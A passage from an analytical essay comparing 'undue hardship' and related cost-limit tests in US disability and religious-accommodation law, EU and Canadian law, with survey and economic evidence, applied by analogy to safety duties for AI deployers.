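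The Eighth Circuit upheld the judgment against Werner in July 2025. Werner's main business was carrying goods, and the court could not see how training one driver differently would significantly affect that. Bloomberg Law's *Werner Enterprises Fails to Undo EEOC’s Deaf Driver Bias Win* (2025) quotes the court as saying that Werner's failure to produce evidence about its overall business was "fatal to its challenge on appeal". The jury had awarded $75,000 in compensation and $36 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *8th Circuit Upholds Verdict Against Nebraska Trucking Company in ADA Violation Case* (2025). The trial judge had reduced this to the statutory maximum of $300,000 and added interest and back pay.

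Werner's position has some merit. Whether a trainer can warn a driver in time is a serious question, and a court that considers the effect on an entire trucking company will rarely find that one trainee makes a difference. But Werner could have tested alternatives to speech, or at least described in detail how its trainers give warnings, and it did neither.

Porter's survey includes several employers who lost for similar reasons:

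- In *Alabi v. Atlanta Public Schools*, a teacher with a hearing disability asked for an interpreter at $62 an hour, or $85,000 for the school year, when he earned $53,000. The court agreed that the cost seemed high. But the school district had no evidence that it had tried to negotiate the rate, looked for an interpreter already on its staff, or worked out the effect on its finances.
- In *Arneson v. Sullivan*, a claims worker with a neurological disorder asked the Social Security Administration for a quiet workspace. Nobody at the agency had found out what one would cost.
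- In *Bryant v. Better Business Bureau of Greater Maryland*, an employee with hearing loss asked for a text telephone that cost $279. Her employer's expert predicted that callers would find it awkward, which the court called a stereotype and not proof of any effect on the business.

What other employers have managed is also evidence. Four other call centres had made Siebel or a similar set-up work for blind staff, two of them by running both modes side by side. Diaz thought this "particularly relevant". Searls had an even closer comparison. A few months after Johns Hopkins withdrew its offer, a hospital in Rochester, New York, hired her and gave her a full-time interpreter. She later won promotions there. This kind of evidence suits AI well because many deployers buy the same program. If thirty firms of similar size have paid for an audit of it, another will have trouble showing that it cannot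 afford one.

Courts also compare an employer's arguments in a lawsuit with what its managers wrote when they refused an accommodation. Johns Hopkins later claimed, as a defence separate from undue hardship, that Searls, a deaf nurse, would endanger patients who needed a response to an alarm. Judge Blake rejected this defence, partly because the managers had told one another in writing that the reason was cost, and none of them had asked Searls how she would respond to an alarm.

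### Employers who win on cost

All the employers in these disputes had large budgets or weak evidence, and most had both. But even a very large employer can win. Porter's example is *Gardner v. Morris*, which the Eighth Circuit decided in 1985. A civil engineer with the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, who had what doctors then called manic depression, applied for a promotion and a transfer to Saudi Arabia. The local medical facilities could not treat him, and the nearest suitable physician was an hour away by air or 13 hours by road. The court concluded that the only workable accommodation was for the Corps to set up its own medical facility there, and that this would be an undue hardship.

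A clinic in the desert might still have been a small share of the Corps's total spending. The court seems to have been influenced as much by the nature of the accommodation as by its cost relative to the employer's budget. This fits the statute, which puts "the nature and cost of the accommodation" in a single factor. Cost relative to budget is therefore not the whole test.

Small employers appear more often in the examples that regulators and legislators gave than in the leading cases. Porter, in *A New Look at the ADA's Undue Hardship Defense*, notes that relatively few hardship cases depend on cost. The Senate committee took its examples from 1977 federal regulations, which Crespi reproduces. A small day-care centre might not have to spend more than a nominal sum, such as the price of adapting a telephone for a secretary with impaired hearing, while a large school district might have to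 provide an aide for a blind teacher. An interpreter for a deaf employee might be reasonable for a state welfare agency but a hardship for a foster care provider. During the debate Senator Tom Harkin, who was managing the bill, said that a pharmacy of his own in Adel, Iowa, probably could not afford a reader for a blind employee, but that IBM might.

These examples show what Congress expected, but neither they nor the cases show where the line lies between the pharmacy and IBM. A $120,000 interpreter would take 3% of the revenue of a 16-person pharmacy that turns over $4 million a year, slightly less than the 3.5% of its budget that Halsted 8 would have lost. But the pharmacy has no parent hospital to help pay. If its yearly profit is $100,000, the interpreter would turn that into a loss, and its owner could truthfully say, as Davis did, that there were no other funds to draw on. She would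 probably win, provided she brought her accounts and had asked about outside funding. The leading cases offer little guidance to the very wide range of employers between this pharmacy and Johns Hopkins, which includes most firms with a few hundred staff.

### The percentages that Congress rejected

Some members of Congress wanted a formula for this reason. Jim Olin, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, proposed the 1990 amendment that the EEOC cites, which would have set a limit of 10% of the worker's salary. According to Corada's *Equality of Opportunity*, a history of the ADA, one supporter called it "the small business amendment", and the National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby for small firms, strongly endorsed it. The House Judiciary Committee had already rejected the same idea, and the full House rejected the amendment by 213 votes to 187, with 32 members not voting.

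Opponents made two main arguments. Patricia Schroeder, a Democrat, said that the cap would favour highly paid workers over cleaners, because it would sort disabled people by income instead of considering each person's needs. Steve Bartlett, a Republican, predicted that the cap would become a minimum, since workers might insist on changes costing 10% of their salary even where a cheaper one would do.

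Bartlett's prediction seems doubtful to me, because an employer may choose the cheapest accommodation that works. Schroeder's objection is much stronger. Searls earned about $59,500, so Olin's amendment would have limited her accommodations to $5,950 a year, while a consultant at the same hospital on $400,000 would have been entitled to up to $40,000 a year. A worker's salary also does not measure what the employer can afford, so the hospital could have refused Searls an interpreter even if it had been ten times richer.

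A second proposal came closer to measuring means. Porter reports that it would have capped spending on accommodations at 5% of annual net profit for businesses with gross receipts of $500,000 or less. It failed by a large margin. A shop with a profit of $30,000 would have owed at most $1,500, and a shop that broke even would have owed nothing. But small business owners have considerable control over profit because they decide how much to pay themselves. The cap would therefore have let some employers limit their own obligations, which Diaz later refused to let Montgomery County do with its $15,000 budget line.

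Both proposals would have been easier to apply than the test Congress adopted, because an employer could have calculated its maximum quickly and without a lawyer. A drafter who wants the same certainty in an AI duty should choose the base of the percentage carefully, since revenue is harder to manipulate than profit.

### How requests add up

Each calculation so far has concerned one request, but an employer may face many, and a cost share of 0.007% per request sets no clear point at which it may stop granting them. A hundred interpreters at Johns Hopkins would cost $12 million a year, or 0.7% of its budget. Posner raised this concern in Vande Zande's case, writing that unlimited obligations to 43 million disabled people could amount to an indirect tax greater than the national debt.

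Porter calls the problem "cumulative hardship" and illustrates it with a department of 12 people in a large manufacturing company. Within about three months, four of them ask for shorter hours. Amy has multiple sclerosis, and her medication disturbs her sleep. Brooke has severe depression, Carl has injured his back, and Dave has kidney failure and needs dialysis three afternoons a week. The manager agrees to the first three requests, and the department starts to fall behind. He would have granted Dave's request without hesitation if it had come first, so the question is whether he can refuse it because it came last.

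Porter found no court that had decided this question under the ADA. The closest case she found was *Stone v. City of Mount Vernon*, a 1997 Second Circuit case about a firefighter left paraplegic by an off-duty accident. The department refused his request for a desk job in the fire alarm bureau, partly because a supervisor feared it might then have to give such jobs to five or ten disabled people. The court said that an employer who had hired none could not use that defence. It added that the number of disabled employees already on the staff would be relevant if the employer also needed people without disabilities.

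An employer may not prove undue hardship by pointing to requests that nobody has made. Courts have said the same in religious cases, where they insist on present hardship. In *Taylor v. Rice*, a case about an HIV-positive applicant to the U.S. Foreign Service, the trial judge came close to the opposite view by counting the cost of accommodating everyone in a similar position. An appeals court reversed the ruling but did not say whether that way of counting was wrong.

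The remark in *Stone* suggests that accommodations already in place count, and I think they must. Suppose a firm of 40 people with revenue of $6 million has agreed to four accommodations at $30,000 a year each. A fifth at the same price would have a cost share of 0.5%, but the share for all five would be 2.5%. A court that looked only at the newest request could find each one affordable until the firm was bankrupt. The statute supports counting them together because it refers to the employer's overall resources, and money committed to earlier accommodations is no longer available.

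Adding requests together, however, puts the risk of refusal on whoever happens to ask last. Porter considers ranking claims by factors such as the severity of the disability, but prefers to give priority to workers who would lose their jobs without the accommodation. On that view Dave, who cannot skip dialysis, has a stronger claim than a colleague who could manage a normal day with some difficulty. She also cites Steven Stuhlbarg's earlier proposal to cap an employer's total yearly spending on accommodations at a percentage of its net assets or net worth. The cap would protect the firm, but it would still leave the last person to ask with nothing.

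In Porter's example, the size of the whole company matters too. A 12-person department may be unable to absorb four reduced schedules, but a company with about 25 plants could probably hire a temporary clerk for the department. The problem is harder for the 40-person firm, which has no other source of staff or money.

The arithmetic is the same for a 40-person deployer that uses five AI programs, each of which needs a $30,000 audit. But the deployer, unlike the employer, can stop using one of the programs. A regulator can also consider all five at once and ask for the most useful audits first, so that people don't lose protection merely because the program that affects them was the last one the firm bought.

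## Choosing how heavy a burden must be

A cost share measures the size of an expense, but a court also needs a threshold above which an expense excuses anyone from paying it. Under the ADA, Johns Hopkins could not refuse to pay for Searls's interpreter. Until 2023, most American courts would probably have let the hospital refuse the same expense if she had requested it on religious grounds, even though that test was also called "undue hardship".

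### Saturdays off at TWA

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work on grounds that include religion. The duty to accommodate religious practice came later, as Schuchman recounts. The EEOC first told employers to accommodate religious needs unless doing so caused "serious inconvenience". A year later it changed the test to "undue hardship", and in 1972 Congress copied that phrase into Title VII. Senator Jennings Randolph, who proposed the amendment, told the Senate that he wanted flexibility and even discretion in how it worked, but he did not define "undue hardship".

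The Supreme Court interpreted it in *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977). Larry Hardison was a clerk in TWA's Kansas City parts store, which ran 24 hours a day, all year. After a religious conversion he stopped working from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday. He then moved to a building where he lacked the seniority to avoid Saturday shifts, and TWA eventually dismissed him. The Court held that the airline did not have to override his colleagues' seniority rights, which is close to the rule it later adopted in *Barnett*. But it added that making TWA "bear more than a de minimis cost" to give him Saturdays off would be an undue hardship. A *de minimis* cost is one too small to be worth noticing.

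Lower courts treated that sentence as the definition of undue hardship for the next 46 years. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit held that Walmart, with annual profits above $11 billion, would suffer undue hardship if it had to help an assistant manager arrange voluntary shift swaps for the Sabbath. Justice Samuel Alito cited that ruling in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected the *de minimis* reading.

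Schuchman had illustrated the gap between religion and disability by comparing the $150 that TWA could refuse to spend with the cost of accommodating Pennsylvania's blind employees. The $150 is a poor measure of that gap, though the gap was real. The figure came from Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent and covered three months' overtime for Hardison's substitutes, after which Marshall thought Hardison could return to his old night shift. The majority doubted that he would have the seniority to do so. Without it, TWA would have paid about $600 a year indefinitely, or roughly $5,000 in 2022 dollars. The majority never held that $150 was too much. It called Marshall's plan unfeasible and referred three times to "substantial" costs or expenditures.

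### Substantial costs after *Groff*

Gerald Groff, an Evangelical Christian, delivered mail for the U.S. Postal Service and would not work on Sundays. When the Service began delivering Amazon parcels on Sundays, he transferred to Holtwood, a rural Pennsylvania station with seven employees, but Sunday deliveries started there too. His colleagues, including the postmaster, covered for him while the Service disciplined him, and in 2019 he resigned. The Third Circuit ruled against him because his absences had burdened colleagues, disrupted the work and lowered morale.

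In Groff v. DeJoy (2023), all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that the lower court had used the wrong test. To refuse a religious accommodation, an employer must show that it would bring "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business", given the employer's nature, size and operating cost. Effects on colleagues count only if they affect the business, and resentment of someone's religion never counts. The employer must also consider alternatives, such as voluntary shift swaps, before it refuses.

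The justices left it to the lower courts to apply this test to Groff. They did not decide whether to measure the cost against a station of seven people or an organisation of more than 600,000. But they suggested that the Third Circuit might have overlooked the option of coordinating with nearby stations that had more staff. This suggests looking beyond the single unit, as Diaz's ruling on Montgomery County did.

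Groff asked the Supreme Court to use the ADA's phrase, "significant difficulty or expense", and to instruct judges to draw on decades of ADA case law. The Court declined to adopt the case law and played down the choice of phrase. Alito wrote that having judges consider all the relevant facts mattered more than "a favored synonym".

The Fourth Circuit treats the "substantial" and "significant" tests as different, though the two words are close synonyms in ordinary English. In *Hall v. Sheppard Pratt Health System, Inc* (2025), Judge Wynn held that employers can show undue hardship more easily against a religious request than against a medical one. Diaz, by then the circuit's chief judge, joined the opinion.

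Carolyn Hall, who admitted patients to an eating-disorders unit at a Maryland hospital system, refused a COVID-19 vaccine on religious grounds. Over 200 of her colleagues asked for religious exemptions, and the hospital granted about two dozen. It granted a little over half of roughly 100 requests for medical exemptions. Staff with a medical exemption who could not work from home had to wear masks and take weekly tests. Hall asked for the same arrangement, but the hospital refused and dismissed her.

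The hospital had strong evidence that outbreaks were a burden. It had recorded 22 in under 14 months, each lasting 10 to 38 days. During an outbreak it suspended group treatment, which was central to the patients' care, and hired temporary staff at higher rates. The eating-disorders unit stopped admitting patients. Hall did not dispute that vaccines slowed transmission, or the evidence that masks and tests worked less well.

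But masks and tests were no more effective for the staff with medical exemptions, so this evidence cannot explain why the hospital accepted the risk from them but not from Hall. Wynn explained the difference by saying that the two laws set different standards. That is a reasonable inference from the justices' refusal to adopt the ADA's test, although Alito never wrote that the religious standard was lower.

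Wynn also counted the 200 requests together, so he did not have to decide whether exempting Hall alone would have been a hardship. Porter could not find any court that had answered this question under the ADA. The requests in Hall's case had actually been made, but Wynn wrote that courts should consider the effect of granting an accommodation to "all similarly situated employees", which could include people who have never asked for one.

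Appeals courts have decided many such cases since 2023. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Religious Accommodations Under Title VII* (2026), a digest from the agency that enforces workplace law in Congress, covers rulings in both directions. Employers won on cost when they had specific figures:

- A New York school district would have needed someone to cover an unvaccinated psychologist's in-person duties. It had paid a prorated salary of $68,030 for such cover during an earlier leave of absence.
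- A television producer would have had to halt filming for ten days, at a cost of $1.5 million to $3 million, whenever an unvaccinated actress had close contact with an infected person.

The Texas prison service lost a case over its refusal to let a trainee officer keep the long hair and beard that his religious vow required. It argued that an inmate could grab his hair in a fight, but it let female officers wear their hair long. It also could not show any cost from the extra time colleagues would spend searching him, and had not considered alternatives.

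An employer can also win without showing any financial loss. In *Williams v. Legacy Health* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled for a medical centre because of the risks to patients and the prospect of staff absences, although the centre had not argued that exemptions from its vaccine policy would be prohibitively expensive. Vaccine disputes make up much of the digest, and many come from hospitals, where one infected employee can do unusual harm. These cases may make *Groff* look easier on employers than it will be in disputes over Sunday shifts or beards.

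### Forecasts and hindsight

An employer who refuses a request is predicting the effects of granting it. Courts disagree about what to do when that prediction may have been wrong. Eight firefighters in Snohomish County, Washington, asked for religious exemptions from a vaccine mandate in October 2021, and their department put them on unpaid leave. According to First Liberty Institute, a non-profit law firm that represented them, neighbouring departments accommodated them without difficulty. Their own department took them back after eight months, still unvaccinated, with no added expense.

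The Ninth Circuit ruled for the department anyway. It accepted the department's concerns about health, widespread absences and the possible loss of a lucrative contract, and would not judge a 2021 decision "with the clarity of hindsight". In a brief supporting the firefighters, the American Hindu Jewish Congress (2026) counted three federal appeals courts that require proof of actual hardship and three, including the Ninth Circuit, that accept a reasonable concern. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question on October 5, 2026, according to its docket in *Petersen v. Snohomish Regional Fire and Rescue* (2026).

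The Ninth Circuit was right that a fire chief has to decide before knowing how a pandemic will go, but that is a weak reason to discount what neighbouring departments were doing at the time, since the chief could have called them. Diaz had given weight to such evidence in Reyazuddin's case. The same dispute would arise under an AI duty, because a deployer that refuses a safety measure will usually be predicting how heavy the burden will be.

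### Shops, cinemas and building work

The ADA uses more than one standard. Title III covers businesses open to the public, such as shops, hotels and clinics, and does not have Title I's fifteen-employee minimum. A 12-person dental practice that has no duties to its receptionist under Title I still has duties to its patients under Title III.

The practice must remove physical barriers in existing buildings where doing so is "readily achievable", which Congress defined as "easily accomplishable and able to be carried out without much difficulty or expense". The Justice Department's examples include installing ramps, rearranging tables, widening doors and putting grab bars in toilets. This duty is lighter than one limited by undue hardship, but the statute lists almost the same factors for both, so a large chain may have to install a lift that a single shop need not. If removing a barrier is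 not readily achievable, the business must serve the customer in another way that is readily achievable, for instance by bringing goods to the kerb.

Courts divide the burden of proof here much as they did in the employment cases. In 2001 the Tenth Circuit ruled against disabled people who wanted a ramp at historic shops in Denver, because they had offered only a speculative design and no firm cost. It required the customer to produce some evidence that a specific change was readily achievable, and the owner then had to persuade the court that it was not. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit adopted a rule that is easier for customers and close to Calabresi's in *Borkowski*, which requires them only to explain plausibly why the cost does not, on its face, exceed the benefit.

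A business must meet a heavier standard for help with communication, such as interpreters, captions or large-print documents. It can refuse only if the help would fundamentally alter what it offers or be an "undue burden", which the regulations define as "significant difficulty or expense", the same words as for employers. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that a cinema chain might have to provide closed captions and that the chain would have to prove any undue burden defence. A business that proves undue burden must still provide another aid if one exists that would not be an undue burden.

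The standard is much stricter for new buildings. A business is exempt from the accessibility rules only where the site makes compliance structurally impracticable, and its finances are irrelevant. A business that makes a major alteration, such as refitting its main sales area, must also make the route to that area accessible, but the regulations treat the cost of this extra work as disproportionate once it exceeds 20% of the cost of the alteration. A shop that spends $100,000 on a refit may therefore have to spend up to $20,000 more on a ramp and an accessible toilet.

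These rules cover the avoidable costs that the employment factors omit. Designing a wide door is much cheaper than widening a narrow one, so the law is strictest at the design stage, when compliance is cheapest. Montgomery County would have been in a weaker position under a rule like this.

### Public bodies and their websites

Under Title II, which covers state and local governments, a public body may refuse to make a service accessible if this would cause "undue financial and administrative burdens". The head of the body, or someone the head designates, must consider all the resources available for the service and give written reasons for refusing. The body must still take any other action that would give disabled people the service as far as possible without causing such burdens.

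Federal agencies have a similar defence. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit held that the Treasury had failed to prove that issuing banknotes that blind people could tell apart would be an undue burden.

In 2024 the Justice Department applied the Title II defence to websites and mobile apps. Its rule requires all state and local bodies to meet the same standard, the middle of three levels in version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. Population affects only the deadline. Bodies serving 50,000 or more people had until April 24, 2026, while smaller bodies and special districts, such as water authorities, had until April 26, 2027.

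The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed both compliance deadlines four days before the earlier one. Larger bodies now have until April 26, 2027, and smaller ones and special districts until April 26, 2028. The law firm Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA* notes that the extension changed nothing else in the regulations, but that the Department signalled a further review of the web requirements.

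The Department explained that it had overestimated the staff and technology available. It said generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. School associations reported that many districts would have to hire people to comply and would struggle to pay them. The federal Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy had asked for either an exemption for some small bodies or a longer delay.

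The National Federation of the Blind objected that the rule already protected bodies in real difficulty, since none had to take on an undue burden. The Department replied that this defence could not replace workable deadlines. Before using it, a body has to assess its resources and write out its reasons, and it may still have to defend a lawsuit. The Department preferred that bodies spend the time and money on fixing their websites.

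This is a serious objection to relying on a case-by-case defence alone. A water authority with three office staff might find the written analysis a burden, and if thousands of small bodies have the same difficulty, it is wasteful to make each of them prove it. But the extension also helped bodies that didn't have this difficulty. Montgomery County received the same extra year as a county that could not afford a web developer, although under the defence it would have had to prove its case and would probably have failed. The Department acknowledged that disabled people might in the meantime have to request accessible versions of documents and wait for them.

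### Disproportionate burden in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's Employment Equality Directive (2000/78) requires employers to take "appropriate measures" for a disabled person unless these would be a "disproportionate burden". The preamble lists financial and other costs, the organisation's size and resources, and the possibility of public funding as considerations. Article 5 adds that a burden is not disproportionate if the state's disability policy sufficiently makes up for it. This offset resembles the EEOC's use of net cost. Unlike Title I, the directive has no minimum number of employees, so it also covers a 12-person firm in Lyon.

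The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the directive but leaves national judges to decide whether a particular burden is disproportionate. Its recent rulings have mostly widened the range of measures that an employer must consider before it can use the defence:

- In *HR Rail* (2022), the Belgian railway dismissed a trainee track worker whose new pacemaker was sensitive to electromagnetic fields. The Court held that the employer had to move him to another job that he could do, if it had a vacancy and the move was not a disproportionate burden.
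- In *Ca Na Negreta* (2024), a Spanish refuse-lorry driver injured his foot at work. Spanish law let his employer end his contract once the authorities recognised his permanent incapacity for his usual job. The Court held that the employer first had to accommodate him or show that it could not do so without a disproportionate burden.
- In *Bervidi* (2025), a mother asked for fixed morning hours so that she could care for her severely disabled son. The Court extended the duty to employees who care for a disabled child, again up to a disproportionate burden. The ADA does not require accommodation for carers.

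Spain changed its law in 2025 in response to the ruling on the lorry driver, and the new law defines "disproportionate" numerically for small firms. For an employer with fewer than 25 workers, adapting a job is an excessive burden if the cost, after any public subsidy, exceeds the greater of six months of the worker's salary and the worker's statutory compensation for unfair dismissal. For a worker on €24,000 a year, the limit is therefore at least €12,000.

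This resembles the salary cap that the House of Representatives rejected in 1990 and likewise favours better-paid workers, but it is less harsh than Olin's 10%. It also applies only to small firms, which most need a quick answer and can least afford a lawyer. Larger Spanish employers still have to justify a refusal by their size, resources and turnover.

### Undue hardship in Canada

Canadian courts use the American phrase "undue hardship" but demand much more of employers. Tawney Meiorin had worked for three seasons as a forest firefighter in British Columbia when the government introduced a fitness test that included running 2.5 kilometres in 11 minutes. Her best time was 49.4 seconds too slow, and she lost her job. Most men passed the test at the first attempt, but only about a third of women did.

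The Supreme Court of Canada restored her to her job in 1999, in the case that lawyers call *Meiorin*. It held that an employer who defends a discriminatory standard must prove three things:

1. It adopted the standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job.
2. It honestly believed that the standard was necessary for that purpose.
3. The standard is reasonably necessary, which means that the employer cannot accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship.

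The government had not shown that a firefighter needed this level of aerobic fitness to work safely. The test also makes employers reconsider the rule itself, whereas an American employer can usually keep a rule and make an exception for one worker.

Canada's Supreme Court had already rejected the American *de minimis* test for religious accommodation. In *Renaud* (1992), a case about a school caretaker who would not work on Friday evenings, it said that the test virtually removed the duty to accommodate. Its earlier *Dairy Pool* decision (1990) listed factors that bear on undue hardship, including cost, the size of the employer, the effect on a collective agreement and, where safety is at stake, the size of the risk and who bears it. The federal Canadian Human Rights Act now limits the considerations to health, safety and cost.

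Under the Ontario Human Rights Commission's policy, a cost is undue only if it would alter the essential nature of the organisation or substantially affect its viability. The policy does not bind courts, and judges have not always required that much. In *Hydro-Québec* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for an electricity company that had dismissed a worker who missed 960 days of work in seven and a half years. The court explained that its earlier decision in *Meiorin* does not require an employer to prove that accommodation is impossible, and that the employer need not fundamentally change the working conditions.

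Canadian courts have also been strict about costs that an organisation could have avoided. VIA Rail, the national passenger railway, bought 139 used carriages in 2000 that passengers could not use in their own wheelchairs, and then argued that alterations would cost too much. In 2007 a narrow majority of the Supreme Court upheld an order to alter some of them. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote that the law requires organisations to prevent new barriers as well as remove old ones.

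### The versions in order

The table ranks the tests from the weakest duty to the strongest. The top and bottom positions are fairly secure, and Congress clearly meant "readily achievable" to demand less than "undue burden". The middle is less certain because no court has compared "readily achievable" with the *Groff* test, and national judges may apply the European test more or less strictly than American judges apply the ADA. The rules for public bodies rank above those for businesses mainly because public bodies must give written reasons.

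| Phrase and setting | Comparison made | Who proves it | One outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More than a de minimis cost": religion at work in the U.S. before 2023 | Cost against a trivial amount | Employer | Walmart did not have to help arrange voluntary shift swaps |
| "Readily achievable": barriers in existing U.S. business premises | Difficulty and expense against the business's resources | Customer suggests a change, then usually the business | Denver shops did not have to add a ramp |
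| "Substantial increased costs": religion at work in the U.S. since 2023 | Cost, including risks to safety, against the particular business | Employer | A Maryland hospital could dismiss an unvaccinated employee |
| "Disproportionate burden": disability at work in the EU | Cost after public funding against size and resources | Employer | A Spanish employer could not dismiss an injured driver without first considering other work |
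| "Undue hardship": disability at work in the U.S. | Net cost against the employer's overall resources, and in some courts against the benefit | Worker shows that the change seems reasonable, then employer | Johns Hopkins could not refuse a $120,000 interpreter |
| "Undue burden": communication with customers of U.S. businesses | Difficulty and expense against the business's resources | Business | A cinema chain had to justify its lack of captions |
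| "Undue financial and administrative burdens": U.S. public bodies | Cost against all resources available for the service | Public body, with written reasons from its head | Under the similar federal rule, the Treasury could not justify banknotes that blind people could not tell apart |
| "Undue hardship": discrimination at work in Canada | Health, safety and cost against what the employer can bear | Employer | Meiorin got her job back |

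## Checking how the test performs in practice

Employers and courts have applied the ADA's version of the undue hardship test since 1992. That is long enough to check whether employers can tell from the test what they must pay for, and what burdens it has placed on them and on the workers it protects.

### How often hardship decides a case

In January 2019, Porter searched Westlaw, a database of court decisions, for rulings that mentioned the ADA and "undue hardship" in the same sentence. Of the 1,935 results, about 120 discussed hardship in much depth, and it decided the outcome in very few. That is an average of between four and five detailed discussions a year nationwide since the ADA's employment rules took effect. Porter, who had taught the subject since 2004, had often told her students that the defence was relatively irrelevant.

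Cost decided relatively few of the cases she studied closely. Courts often gave weight to the burden on colleagues and to an employer's withdrawal of an accommodation it had granted. She also found that courts often confused hardship with the earlier question of whether an accommodation is reasonable. Her count may understate how often cost matters, since a judge who follows Posner can reject an expensive request as unreasonable without considering hardship.

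Porter thinks there are few cases mainly because workers used to lose before courts considered hardship. The Supreme Court read "disability" narrowly, holding in *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999) that severely short-sighted twins who wanted to be pilots were not disabled, because their glasses corrected their sight. Lower courts then ruled that people with epilepsy, diabetes or multiple sclerosis fell outside the Act. According to one study that Porter cites, employers won 92% of the ADA cases that went to court in the first decade. Congress widened the definition in 2008, and Porter expected more hardship rulings to follow.

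Low cost is another reason. Mastroianni, the EEOC's lawyer, told Bloomberg Law in 2016 that the agency saw few complaints about cost because most accommodations are cheap. Morris, who advises employers, agreed that cost was not significant in most cases. In his experience, hardship usually came from something else, such as a request that would in effect remove an essential job function.

Precedent offers little numerical guidance. In the best-documented disputes that large employers lost, the accommodation cost about 0.01% of the whole employer's budget or less. The audit in the earlier example would cost the 12-person firm 1.5% of its revenue, more than 100 times that share, and those rulings don't help to decide whether that is too much. An early draft of the Act set a clearer limit, excusing an employer only if the accommodation threatened the survival of the business. Supporters called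 this the "bankruptcy provision", but Congress dropped it as a compromise. Morris complained that recent rulings had nearly brought it back for large employers.

An AI duty might produce even fewer rulings. A worker who asks for an interpreter knows when her employer refuses, but an applicant whom a hiring program ranks 200th may not know that the program misjudged her, or even that the firm used one.

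### What accommodations cost

The most widely quoted cost figures come from the Job Accommodation Network, a free advice service that the US Department of Labor funds. The Network's report of May 2023 covers 2019 to 2022. According to HR Daily Advisor, 720 employers gave cost information:

| Type of cost | Share of employers | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | – |
| One-time | 43.3% | $300 |
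| Ongoing, every year | 7.2% | $3,750 a year |

Of the 1,328 employers who rated how well their accommodations worked, 68.4% chose "very effective" or "extremely effective". According to the Pacific ADA Center's *New report shows workplace accommodations are usually low in cost* (2025), the Network's newer report also shows that most employers report little or no cost.

These figures come from employers who had contacted the Network for advice, so they are not from a random sample. As the blog Workers' Compensation (2023) notes, the Network interviewed them by telephone until 2019 and has used online questionnaires since, which brought in more employers but makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. Only about 52 of the 720 respondents reported an ongoing cost, so the $3,750 median depends on a small group. A median is also a poor guide to the most expensive requests. Searls's interpreter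 would have cost $120,000 a year, 32 times the median for ongoing costs.

In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Employment of People with Disabilities*, the economist Thomas DeLeire (2003) argued that such surveys seriously understate what the law costs. They include changes that employers would have made without any law, and they record job restructuring as free because the employer buys no equipment. They also leave out the requests that employers refused, which were probably more expensive. DeLeire pointed to a 1982 study of federal contractors in which the average cost was low, but 8% of accommodations cost more than $2,000, 4% more than $5,000 and 2% more than $20,000 (over $37,000 in 2001 dollars).

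His first objection is only partly fair. A survey that includes voluntary changes understates the cost of the legal duty, but it still correctly describes what employers spend on accommodation. The absence of refused requests is the more serious problem, because the hardship test exists for the requests that employers want to refuse.

Even so, typical accommodations are clearly cheap, which may be why the vagueness of the test has done limited damage. An employer who receives a $300 request does not need to work out where the limit lies. AI safety measures could cost much more. The $30,000 audit costs 100 times the median one-time accommodation and eight times the median ongoing one. If measures of that size were common, small deployers would have to ask almost every time whether a measure was an undue hardship, and the test has not been used that often under the ADA.

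How an employer pays for accommodations also affects which ones it is willing to make. At a 2024 workshop, the economist Douglas Kruse reported on yearly surveys of mostly large companies that had joined a disability organisation (proceedings published as the National Academies' *Workforce and Workplace Trends in Disability and Disability Policy*, 2025). Better accommodation practices were associated with more disabled hires and fewer departures. He also advised paying for accommodations at company level, as the manager of Halsted 8 had wanted her hospital to do. Because these companies chose to join, the results may not hold for less willing employers.

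### Whether the ADA reduced employment

Economists have asked whether a duty to spend money on disabled workers made employers less willing to hire them. Acemoglu and Angrist (2001), in *Consequences of Employment Protection*, explain why the effect is ambiguous in theory. Accommodation costs and the threat of lawsuits over dismissal make disabled workers more expensive to employ, but rejected applicants can also sue, which gives employers a reason to hire them. Of the charges that reached the EEOC directly between July 1992 and September 1997, 62.9% concerned dismissal or a similar loss of a job and only 9.4% concerned hiring, so Acemoglu and Angrist expected the added expense to have the stronger effect.

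Acemoglu and Angrist (2001) used a large national household survey to compare the weeks that disabled and non-disabled people worked each year from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for age, schooling, race and region. If economic changes affected both groups equally, a gap that widened after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect in July 1992 would suggest that the law was the cause.

The gap did widen for people under 40. Between 1987 and 1993, disabled men aged 21 to 39 lost 1.4 weeks of work a year relative to non-disabled men, and by 1995 they had lost 2.9. Disabled women of the same age had lost 2.8 weeks by 1992 and 5.0 by 1994. These are large falls for people who had been working about 20 weeks a year. Disabled men aged 40 to 58 had lost about two weeks in 1993, but the effect had faded by 1996, and there was no clear effect on disabled women of that age. Relative wages did not clearly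 change.

DeLeire (2000), in *The Wage and Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act*, reached a similar result with a different survey. He found that employment among disabled men was on average 7.2 percentage points lower after the Act than before it, with no change in wages. But the decline he found began in 1990, when Congress passed the Act, two years before employers had to comply. Employers may have reacted early, though Acemoglu and Angrist saw no sign of that in their own data. Something else may also have already been reducing employment among disabled people.

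Acemoglu and Angrist also compared firms of different sizes, which matters most for a duty that scales with a firm's resources. They predicted that the Act would have the largest effect on firms big enough to be covered but too small to absorb the costs easily. They classed employers as small (fewer than 25 employees), medium (25 to 99) or large (100 or more). After 1992, disabled people's chances of working at a medium-sized firm fell more steeply than at a small one. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak. For men under 40, the difference between medium and small firms had a t-statistic of 1.4, and researchers usually look for about 2 before ruling out chance. Young disabled women's chances of working at large firms fell too.

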